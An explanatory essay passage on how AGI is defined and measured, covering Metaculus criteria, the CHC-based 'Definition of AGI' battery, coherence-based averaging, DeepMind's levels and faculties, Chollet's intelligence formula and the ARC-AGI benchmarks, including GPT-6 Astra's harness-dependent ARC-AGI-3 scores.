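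Measuring the fraction of jobs a system can do avoids the problem of requiring it to pass every test. A system that could do seventy jobs out of a hundred would score 70 per cent, rather than zero for failing the rest. But somebody must still choose a pass mark before the fraction can be used to date the arrival of AGI. The score also depends on how one counts jobs, since a country might list "nurse" as one job or as twenty specialities. Testing a machine as a nurse would also take far longer than giving it an SAT paper.

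### The case for a question that can be settled

The main defence of the Metaculus lists is that forecasts are of little use if nobody can score them. The Manifold market on "weak AGI" used looser wording. It was to resolve as "yes" if industry experts agreed that AI had reached this level by the end of 2025. One user wanted to bet but rejected that rule on the grounds that industry experts are biased. Another used the Metaculus criteria, which at least gave him something definite to predict, and bet against it, citing the Atari game and the unified clause.

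Critics reply that a test with a clear pass mark can still measure the wrong thing. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* gives the hypothetical example of someone training GPT-5 further on SAT mathematics, Winograd questions and Montezuma's Revenge. The same network would handle all three and could talk about what it was doing, so it would count as unified. But the extra training would have taught it three particular skills, and might even have made it worse at unrelated tasks.

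Similar doubts apply to the harder list. In a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the market's creator will be comfortable calling the system that meets the list's criteria AGI. In April 2026 they put the chance that the criteria would prove too weak at 76 per cent. The creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might still meet them.

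A forecaster can accept all of this and still keep the list. The question doesn't have to capture what general intelligence is, as long as people treat the median as a forecast about four named tests. But the question's title uses the phrase "general AI system", and forecasters who haven't read the criteria closely may be predicting whatever that phrase brings to mind. If enough of them do, the median is no longer a reliable forecast even of the four tests.

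## Scoring systems against the range of human abilities

The Metaculus lists each combine four tests that no theory of intelligence connects. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) based their tests on a standard psychological theory of how human mental abilities divide up. They count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They selected ten abilities from the theory and described tests for each. A system can earn up to ten points per ability, and it counts as AGI if it earns all hundred.

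The paper appeared in October 2025, with a revised version in December. Its thirty-three authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of them. In the revised version, GPT-4 scores 27 per cent and GPT-5 scores 57 per cent.

### The theory behind the ten abilities

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, and is based on a statistical method called *factor analysis*. Suppose a thousand adults each take a vocabulary test, a history quiz, a jigsaw puzzle and a test of imagining rotated shapes. People with large vocabularies will probably know a lot of history, and people who are quick at jigsaws will probably be good at rotating shapes. Vocabulary and jigsaw scores will be less closely correlated.

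Psychologists use factor analysis to find a small number of hidden variables, or *factors*, that could produce a pattern like this. Here they would probably find one factor for knowledge and one for visual ability. If people who do well on any one test also tend to do slightly better on the others, there is also a case for a general factor, which psychologists call *g*.

After more than a century of such studies, the theory has three layers. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), *g* is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing are in the middle, and more than eighty narrow abilities are at the bottom. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) describes the broad abilities as correlated but separable. Nearly all major IQ tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, at least implicitly. Kevin McGrew, who combined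 Carroll's model with Cattell and Horn's, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

McGrew's own list has sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities like these because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. Each of their ten abilities is worth the same:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
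| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
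| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

*A Definition of AGI* calls GPT-5's results "jagged" because the model does so well on some abilities and so badly on others. The table understates this unevenness, since a system that beats every human at mathematics still gets only ten points for it.

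Aguilera Briones credits Hendrycks and colleagues with using a theory that they can't rewrite to suit a verdict about AI. But he points out that they still had to decide how to adapt the human tests, what conditions to set for memory, how much each ability counts and how to combine the results. Giving every ability equal weight doesn't avoid this problem, because the result depends on how the abilities are divided. McGrew's list, for example, treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and averaged the two scores, GPT-5 would have scored 61 per cent for the same answers.

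GPT-5's score of 57 per cent is also a poor guide to what the best current systems would score, because GPT-5 is now an old model. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Turning an ability into points

On-the-spot reasoning is a good example of how the scoring works. Its ten points cover five narrower abilities:

- *Deduction* (2 points) means drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are. A system gets both points if it answers 86 per cent of the questions in a logic benchmark correctly, which is about human level.
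- *Induction* (4 points) means working out a rule from examples. The testers use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which one piece is missing from a grid of patterns. Half the points are for puzzles shown as pictures and half are for puzzles described in words.
- *Theory of mind* (2 points) means keeping track of what other people know. One question asks whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps is likely to be aware that the crisps inside are mouldy.
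- *Planning* (1 point) includes tasks like fitting three cities, the available flights and a meeting with a friend into a 14-day trip.
- *Adaptation* (1 point) uses a card-sorting test in which the system has to infer the rule from feedback and notice when it changes without warning. It can make at most 14 errors.

GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction, and no marks for adaptation. The induction and adaptation tasks are related to the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems.

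The induction test is scored quite coarsely. In each format, a system gets no points if it does worse than the median person, one point if it falls between the median and the 90th percentile, and two points if it is at or above the 90th percentile. A system at the 89th percentile therefore gets the same score as one at the 51st, and half the score of one at the 90th.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the battery as a list of tasks, not a fixed set of questions. They name benchmarks for many of the tasks, but a good benchmark score usually isn't enough. They also want testers to try reworded questions, because companies sometimes train their models on material very similar to the tests. When a benchmark becomes useless, testers can replace it without changing the definition. This avoids the trouble that Metaculus had when the Loebner Prize ended, but it makes the score less definite. Hendrycks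 and colleagues accept that people may grade the same system differently, and suggest that readers decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks require competition-level algebra, multivariable calculus and a score in the top tenth of the population on both versions of Raven's puzzles. One point is for producing simple videos, such as a clip of a bear catching a fish, which few people could do without tools. A historian who has forgotten calculus would fall short, as would most other historians. The paper acknowledges that a score of 100 per cent represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything in the battery, rather than someone with a college degree.

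"A Definition of AGI" doesn't report how any adults scored on its whole battery of tests. Without those results, it is hard to say how far GPT-5, which scored 57 per cent, was from an ordinary educated person. The gap would be 38 points if that person scored 95 per cent, but 18 points if they scored 75.

### Capability contortions

GPT-5's worst result was a zero for long-term memory storage. To test this ability, a tester gives the system new information in one session and asks about it in another, after the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experiences. The tester turns off external tools such as web search. The tester might introduce several fictional people and later ask which one is a botanist. In another test, a user mentions a new job, and the tester checks a week later whether the system still refers to the old one.

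Many users may not notice this weakness because current models have long *context windows*, which let them take in a lot of text at once. A model given an entire codebase at the start of a conversation may appear to know the project well, but it has to read everything again in the next conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a *capability contortion*, in which a system uses a strength to make up for a serious weakness and so looks more general than it is. They argue that relying on a long context is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and stops working when a task involves days or weeks of accumulated information.

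Their other example is web search, which can make a model's memory seem reliable when the model would often have made up an answer without it. Searching a database also doesn't give the model a growing record of its own experiences.

People also use workarounds. A lawyer checks the statute instead of reciting it from memory, and nobody accuses her of faking her legal knowledge. But she would still remember yesterday's meeting with her client if she lost her notes, whereas GPT-5 showed no such memory on this battery.

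One objection to a contortion, in which a system compensates for a missing ability, is that it eventually fails. Anyone who holds a behavioural definition can accept this, since a system that loses track of a project after a fortnight will do the project badly. Hendrycks and colleagues also object that a system could solve general tasks this way without having the underlying abilities people have, which brings them closer to a process definition. Suppose somebody built a cheap context window that could hold ten years of conversations and carried it over into every new session. On a behavioural view, the system would remember things perfectly well. Hendrycks and colleagues allow memory to take an unusual form, such as an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings, but their rules don't specify whether this context window would count.

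### How to combine the scores

A system could score 90 per cent on this battery without being able to store any new memories. The paper describes this as a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what the system could do, and therefore recommends publishing all ten scores as well as the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the fault is in the averaging. An ordinary average lets strong abilities compensate for missing ones, whereas Fourati thinks that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area. The proposed alternative starts with a family of averages called *generalised means*:

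$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of abilities, $s_i$ is the score for ability $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p$ controls how much strong scores can make up for weak ones. When $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. When $p = -1$, it gives the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even further.

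Consider a balanced system that scores 0.6 on all ten abilities and an uneven one that scores 1 on five of them and 0.2 on the other five. The balanced system gets 0.6 whichever mean we use. The uneven one does not:

$$\text{Arithmetic mean} = \frac{5 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.2}{10} = 0.6$$

$$\text{Geometric mean} = \left(1^5 \times 0.2^5\right)^{1/10} = \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$$

Its harmonic mean is lower still, at about 0.33.

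Fourati doesn't choose a single value of $p$, but averages the results over all values from −1 to 1:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent. Fourati used the first version of *A Definition of AGI*, which gave GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58 per cent, although the detailed scores reproduced in Fourati's appendix add up to 57.

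All of these means reach 100 per cent only when all ten scores do, so the choice of average doesn't affect what counts as AGI. Fourati and Hendrycks therefore disagree about how to describe a system that falls short of AGI. Because each ability is capped at ten points, a system can't earn extra points for superhuman mathematics to offset a poor memory.

Fourati's composite is very sensitive to the value used in place of zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth, which is intended to be too small to affect the results. With GPT-5's revised scores, the composite is about 23 per cent if the zero for memory storage becomes one millionth, and about 36 per cent if it becomes one hundredth. A battery with a few tasks for each ability can't measure the difference between no long-term memory and one per cent of the human level, yet that difference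 changes the composite by about thirteen percentage points.

A more basic objection is that formulas treating all ten abilities alike can't account for how much a missing ability matters, which depends on what else relies on it. A deaf chemist who gets full marks on nine abilities and zero for auditory processing would have an ordinary average of 90 per cent, but a geometric mean of only 25 per cent, even with Fourati's replacement for zeros. It would be absurd to conclude that her intelligence is barely general.

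Fourati defends the composite as more valid by pointing out that it comes close to the models' results on some difficult reasoning benchmarks. For example, GPT-4's composite score of 7 per cent is close to its score of about 6 per cent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, so the match may be a coincidence.

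The full profile is more useful than either average. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) points out that an average can erase distinctions that later claims depend on. For example, an employer who wants an assistant for a year-long project needs to know about its memory.

### Do human abilities divide up a machine?

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups mental abilities based on comparisons between people. Machines learn differently, so their abilities might not fall into the same groups. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) suggests that applying the theory to language models may be a category error.

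In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac ran a factor analysis on models instead of people, to test whether the models' benchmark scores would show some of the theory's broad abilities, such as reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. They found only two factors, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). One combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The other, which they called "Artificial General Ability" by analogy with *g*, affected every benchmark and accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance in the scores.

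Newer studies also find a dominant general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and put the figure at 90 per cent. Psychologists typically attribute 40 to 60 per cent to *g* in people. An earlier study of 29 models found three separate factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, so the number of factors seems to depend partly on which models and tests a study includes.

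One general ability can explain nearly everything in this evidence even though GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and nothing for memory storage, because factor analysis can only detect abilities in which the subjects differ. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so comparing them would reveal nothing about it. The five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also cover only knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, so they couldn't have revealed separate factors for memory storage, hearing or speed.

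The general factor may not be much like human *g*, either. If we tested children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would rise together, because older children are better at all three. Something similar may happen with models, since newer and larger ones tend to be better at everything developers measure. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research, including Ilić and Gignac's, which found that many capabilities are highly correlated with the amount of computing used in training. A model's "general ability" might therefore largely measure how much its developer spent.

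The human theory has the same limitation. If every healthy adult had some ability to the same degree, comparing adults would not reveal it, and a machine could lack it without losing points on the battery.

The ten abilities can still serve as a checklist. A system that could do everything on a good list of human abilities would match humans in those respects, however its own abilities were organised. But testers can't simply apply two conclusions about people to AI. First, a person's good score on Raven's puzzles predicts good scores on many other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this may not hold for AI, which is one reason they give reasoning no extra weight. Second, within each ability, a model that passes the sample tasks might fail others that any person with the same score could do. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, but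 the total can measure power only if the ten scores reflect parts that work together, as an engine's do.

### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts systems into a grid instead of using a single pass mark. The grid has columns for narrow and general systems and a row for each level of performance. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The paper classed the protein-folding program AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging.

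Comparing systems with *skilled* adults avoids rating a machine that speaks no Finnish as equal to the median adult, who doesn't speak it either. With the grid, people can also say that a system is general without claiming that it is very good. One of the paper's principles is to judge what a system can do, not the process behind it, so a machine doesn't have to think like a human or be conscious to qualify. But the paper didn't specify a set of tests, so it is hard to decide which row a general system belongs in.

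Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., March 2026) proposes ten "cognitive faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem-solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

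This list draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychological testing. Unlike the battery, it has separate categories for attention and metacognition but not for mathematics, general knowledge or speed. Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want testers to measure it. They don't expect human faculties to fit machines exactly, since some may be irrelevant to AI and some AI systems have abilities that humans lack, such as perceiving the world with laser scanners.

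Burnell and colleagues criticise existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with humans. They propose giving the same tests, with the same instructions and tools, to the AI and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The questions would stay private, and an independent organisation would check the tests and the results. For each faculty, the researchers would report the percentage of people the system outperforms.

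They don't combine these percentages into one score or say which profile would count as AGI. A system below the human median on any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real tasks, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want more evidence before drawing conclusions about the system.

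Being above the median in all ten faculties is harder than being an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would manage it, because each faculty would halve the number who qualified. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the real proportion would be higher, but still well below half.

Hendrycks and colleagues turn off web search when they test a model's memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use and outsiders often can't separate the model from the software around it. They would also count any form of memory that keeps track of information over time, so the ten-year context window would presumably pass. But they acknowledge that a system that looks up a historical date online shows that it can search, not that it remembers. They also note that if tools count, the same model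 becomes more intelligent when given a better *harness*, the software that feeds it tasks, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. They leave testers to settle these problems for each test.

So far, this is a plan for measuring systems, and the paper's three example profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are inadequate for the plan, partly because many of the good ones are public and models may have trained on the answers. They found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, social cognition and learning. The gap in learning tests is a problem for any definition of AGI that requires a machine to learn new jobs. Many current systems learn only during training or within a single conversation, but Burnell and colleagues think a robust system should also be able to acquire new skills and retain them over time.

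## Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

A test of learning has to separate what a system learns during the test from what it knew beforehand. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) based his definition of intelligence on this distinction. He argued that skill at a task never shows intelligence by itself, because developers can produce as much skill as they like by training a system on unlimited examples of the task or by writing the necessary knowledge into it.

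This matters more for machines than for people, as in the case of chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could presumably learn many other things in the same way. A chess program may beat that person because its programmers used their own intelligence and knowledge of chess to write it, and because its computer is fast. Chollet uses this difference to answer the complaint that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine masters something new. He thinks skill at chess is good evidence of a general ability to learn only in players that have to learn the game.

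He therefore defined intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how little prior knowledge and experience a system needs to learn a new skill. He wanted to give researchers a better target than winning at board games and video games, and didn't claim that this was the one true definition.

### Chollet's formula

In slightly simplified notation, Chollet's formula for a system's intelligence is

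$$I = \underset{T \,\in\, \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

- $T$ is a task, and the *scope* is the set of tasks over which we average.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is how much we value reaching it.
- $C$ is a *curriculum*, the series of situations and feedback that the system meets while learning. The sum includes only curricula after which the system can solve the task, and $p_C$ is the probability of each one.
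- $GD$ is *generalisation difficulty*, or how far the solution goes beyond what the training required.
- $P$ stands for *priors*, the share of the solution that the system already had at the start.
- $E$ is *experience*, the relevant new information that the system received while learning.

Chollet measures the last three against the Kolmogorov complexity of the solution, which is the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough.

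Generalisation difficulty ($GD$) is the share of a working solution that somebody would still have to supply if they had only the system's starting state and the shortest program that did perfectly in training. If that program already passes the test, $GD$ is zero and the task provides no evidence about intelligence. Suppose a program learns that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if the number is above zero". If the test number is −0.1 and the right label is "true", this rule fails, but a longer program that stored both training numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. Legg and Hutter reward systems for expecting simple patterns, whereas Chollet thinks the simplest rule that fits the past often discards something that will matter later.

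Suppose two programs learn a new card game and end up playing equally well. The designers of the specialist have already given it most of the strategy, so its priors are 0.8, its experience is 0.2 and its generalisation difficulty is 0.1. The novice knows little more than what cards are. Its priors are 0.1, its experience is 0.9 and its generalisation difficulty is 0.4. (All these numbers are invented.) If we set the value and the required skill to 1, and both programs always succeed, their scores are

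$$I_{\text{specialist}} = \frac{0.1}{0.8 + 0.2} = 0.1$$

$$I_{\text{novice}} = \frac{0.4}{0.1 + 0.9} = 0.4$$

The novice is four times as intelligent on this measure, although it needed much more practice. A slower novice might have to repeat the same lessons before learning them. Chollet counts the information again each time, so the slower novice's experience could rise to 1.9, and its score would then be 0.2, half the first novice's.

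Block's lookup table scores zero on Chollet's measure of intelligence because it starts with the whole solution and has nothing left to generalise. Chollet thus agrees with Block that the table is not intelligent, but he bases this on where its replies came from and makes no claim about what thinking is like inside a system.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people mean by the word. An old doctor may be slow to learn new software and still make brilliant diagnoses from what she already knows. Chollet would say that her diagnoses come from intelligence she used earlier, when she was learning medicine, but most people would probably say that she is using her intelligence now.

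As with Legg and Hutter's formula, nobody can calculate the score exactly. Chollet therefore proposed a benchmark to go with it.

### Three generations of puzzles

Chollet's benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of a thousand puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of "before" and "after" grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns each "before" into its "after" and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In one puzzle, a diagonal line crosses the grid and bounces off a red obstacle.

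The puzzles avoid words, arrows and anything else that people have to be taught. They assume only what psychologists call *Core Knowledge*, a few ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that humans may be born with. Every puzzle is supposed to be new to both the system and its developers, so that nobody can prepare for it.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that the best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the tasks by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. The foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. Language models did much worse at first. In a statement that Willison (2024) reposted, Chollet said that they took four years to go from 0 per cent with GPT-3 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7 per cent in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation.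 Chollet called this a surprising and important advance. Later models have scored higher.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the new version kept the grids and the aim of being "easy for humans, hard for AI", but removed puzzles that programs could solve by near-trivial means. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most of the original puzzles needed only one or two steps of reasoning, which made them vulnerable to brute-force search. A puzzle in the new version can include a small key that assigns colours to shapes by their number of holes, which the test-taker has to recognise as a key before using it to colour the rest of the grid. People took about 300 seconds on average to solve a puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent, below the 85 per cent needed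 for the grand prize.

Developers had meanwhile found ways to improve their models' skill at the puzzles without necessarily improving their ability to learn. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that the leading models had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct mapping from ARC's numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the mapping.

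Designers can also build the knowledge into the model. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model designed around the structure of ARC grids and trained only on ARC data. Training it and producing its answers took about four hours on one chip. Cognizant reports that the model solved about 76 per cent of the first version's public puzzles but only about 17 per cent on the second version. In Chollet's terms, it is much more like the specialist than the novice.

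ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. In the public game ls20, the player moves a block through a maze. Some squares change a symbol in the corner of the screen, and the player has to make it match the symbol on a door before going through. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The player has three lives to work them out by pressing keys and watching what happens.

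When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9 per cent with another.

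### Ten actions against a hundred

In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to finish the games and also do so in few moves. If $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number the machine took, the machine's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 100, the ratio is 0.1, which is squared to give a score of 1 per cent instead of 10. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent instead of 50. The designers wanted a large difference in score between systems that play nearly as well as people and systems that try everything until something works. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) treats exploration as a trade-off, since a player who explores too little won't understand the game and one who explores too much uses too many actions.

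The example of 100 actions is slightly misleading, because official runs stop once a model has used five times the median human number of actions. A model that needed 100 actions would usually reach that limit before finishing the level and score zero for it.

The cap of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the results. According to the paper, the cap limits a level's score to 115 per cent, but the formula squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow about 132 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth is worth a third of the score, and a system that finishes only the first four can get at most two-thirds. The total score is the average over all games and can't exceed 100 per cent.

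Ten members of the public tried each game. At launch, the human baseline was the action count of the second-best player. A revision of the paper in April 2026 replaced this with the "upper median" of the people who completed the level. Suppose five people complete a level, in 8, 10, 12, 15 and 30 actions. The baseline is 10 under the launch rule and 12 under the revised one, so a machine that takes 20 actions scores 25 per cent under the first and 36 per cent under the second.

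Both rules leave out everyone who failed to finish the level, so the baseline is higher than ordinary human performance. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two of the ten testers completed each one, not that any one person could complete them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. A system that scores 60 per cent might therefore learn these games better than most people.

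### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI argued in the same article that the official harness understated its models' abilities. After every move, the harness discarded the private reasoning behind it. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record of a game grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but otherwise had to work out the game again on every turn.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called *compaction*, summarised a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol then scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and produced a sixth as much text.

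When Astra came out on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for two harnesses on the foundation's unpublished semi-private games.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over between moves | Notes that the model chooses to keep | The model's private reasoning, with long conversations condensed |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
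| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |

The Provider Adapter run cost less because the model kept its earlier conclusions and didn't have to work them out again. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even with its reasoning setting off (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). For these games, keeping earlier work mattered more than reasoning longer about each move.

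Constantin's headline goes too far, though. The harness made a large difference to both models' scores, but it can't account for most of the difference between them. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, and she rightly points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. But Astra scored 55 percentage points higher than Sol on that same harness. In OpenAI's July experiment, Sol ran with retained reasoning and compaction and got only 38.3 per cent, on games that were easier than the ones Astra played.

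Whether 62.7 or 99.9 is the better figure depends on the question, but 99.9 is better evidence of whether Astra can learn the games. A person playing them remembers why she made her last move, so it seems odd to compare her with a machine that isn't allowed to. The foundation originally objected mainly to harnesses that people had designed with ARC in mind. In one test, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. Retaining reasoning, by contrast, is a general setting that contains no hints about the games.

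The lower score is better for comparing companies' models because the Standard harness is the same for all of them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (October 2026) describes the adapter as proprietary and unavailable to rival developers. Outsiders also can't read the reasoning the adapter carries forward.

After the launch, OpenAI revised five of the metrics it had published for Astra, according to Constantin. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores apparently did not change, since Live Science still gave the same figures a month later.

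OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model has saturated ARC-AGI-3, meaning that it has reached the top of the scale. This claim is fair for the adapter result. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, and Live Science puts the average saving at 51.7 per cent per level. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had said that a system would beat the test by matching human efficiency on games that were new to it.

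The foundation denies that beating the test amounts to AGI, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to this model. According to Live Science, the foundation's reason is that the games are closed and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and nothing from outside the game interferes, which is rarely true of real work.

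Before Astra's result, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the foundation hired for ARC-AGI-3, had said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturating the test wouldn't mean that we had AGI. But he thought people could be very confident that AGI didn't exist while the test remained unsolved.

Even that weaker claim depends on a fair test. A generally intelligent system with no memory of its own reasoning might have failed ARC-AGI-3 in the spring, and the foundation would have taken the failure as evidence that the system was not generally intelligent. Sol's score of 38.3 per cent was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, so Donkers's conclusion may have been right for that model, but nobody could have known this from the official score.

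### How much of the formula the score measures

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the 2019 formula than the earlier versions did, though its score still covers only part of it. Chollet had complained that his own puzzles were scored only as right or wrong, and suggested measuring how much feedback a test-taker needed before it could reliably solve a task. The new games use a similar measure, the number of actions taken.

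| Part of the formula | What ARC-AGI-3 does |
|---|---|
| Scope of tasks | Uses turn-based games on a coloured grid |
| Value of each task | Counts every game equally |
| Required skill | Requires the system to finish the level |
| Generalisation difficulty | Tries to make every game new, but doesn't measure how new it is |
| Priors | Avoids language and culture, but doesn't measure what the system already knows |
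| Experience | Counts actions and compares them with a human baseline |

The designers have one rough check on novelty. If a single program could solve two games and be less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games are probably too similar. This borrows Chollet's idea of measuring similarity by program length, but it compares the games only with one another, so it can't show how much a game resembles something in a model's training data.

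The lack of a measure of priors is the most serious problem. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but the two are the same only if the learners start with similar knowledge. In the card-game example, the specialist needed much less experience than the novice because its designers had already given it most of the answer. A score that counted only experience would put the specialist far ahead, but Chollet's formula puts the novice ahead by four to one.

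Nobody has shown that Astra is like the specialist. It may have few priors relevant to these games, and Chollet's formula doesn't penalise a system for irrelevant knowledge. But a large language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which presumably includes a great deal about video games and puzzles. A developer could also have trained it on invented games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The foundation says it wants to discount such preparation as far as possible, but nobody can tell from a score how much of it took place.

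In 2019, Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive priors than a test assumes should not take that test. Read strictly, this rule would exclude every leading model and might also exclude the human testers, who were adults in San Francisco and had probably played some video games. The comparison is between two kinds of experienced player, which is useful but quite different from the comparison in the formula.

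The number of actions is also an imperfect measure of experience. Somebody who understands a maze completely may still need forty moves to walk through it, and those moves teach her nothing. Comparing the machine's total with a human's partly corrects for this, because both have to walk the same distance. The total also excludes the machine's internal reasoning and tool use, however long they take.

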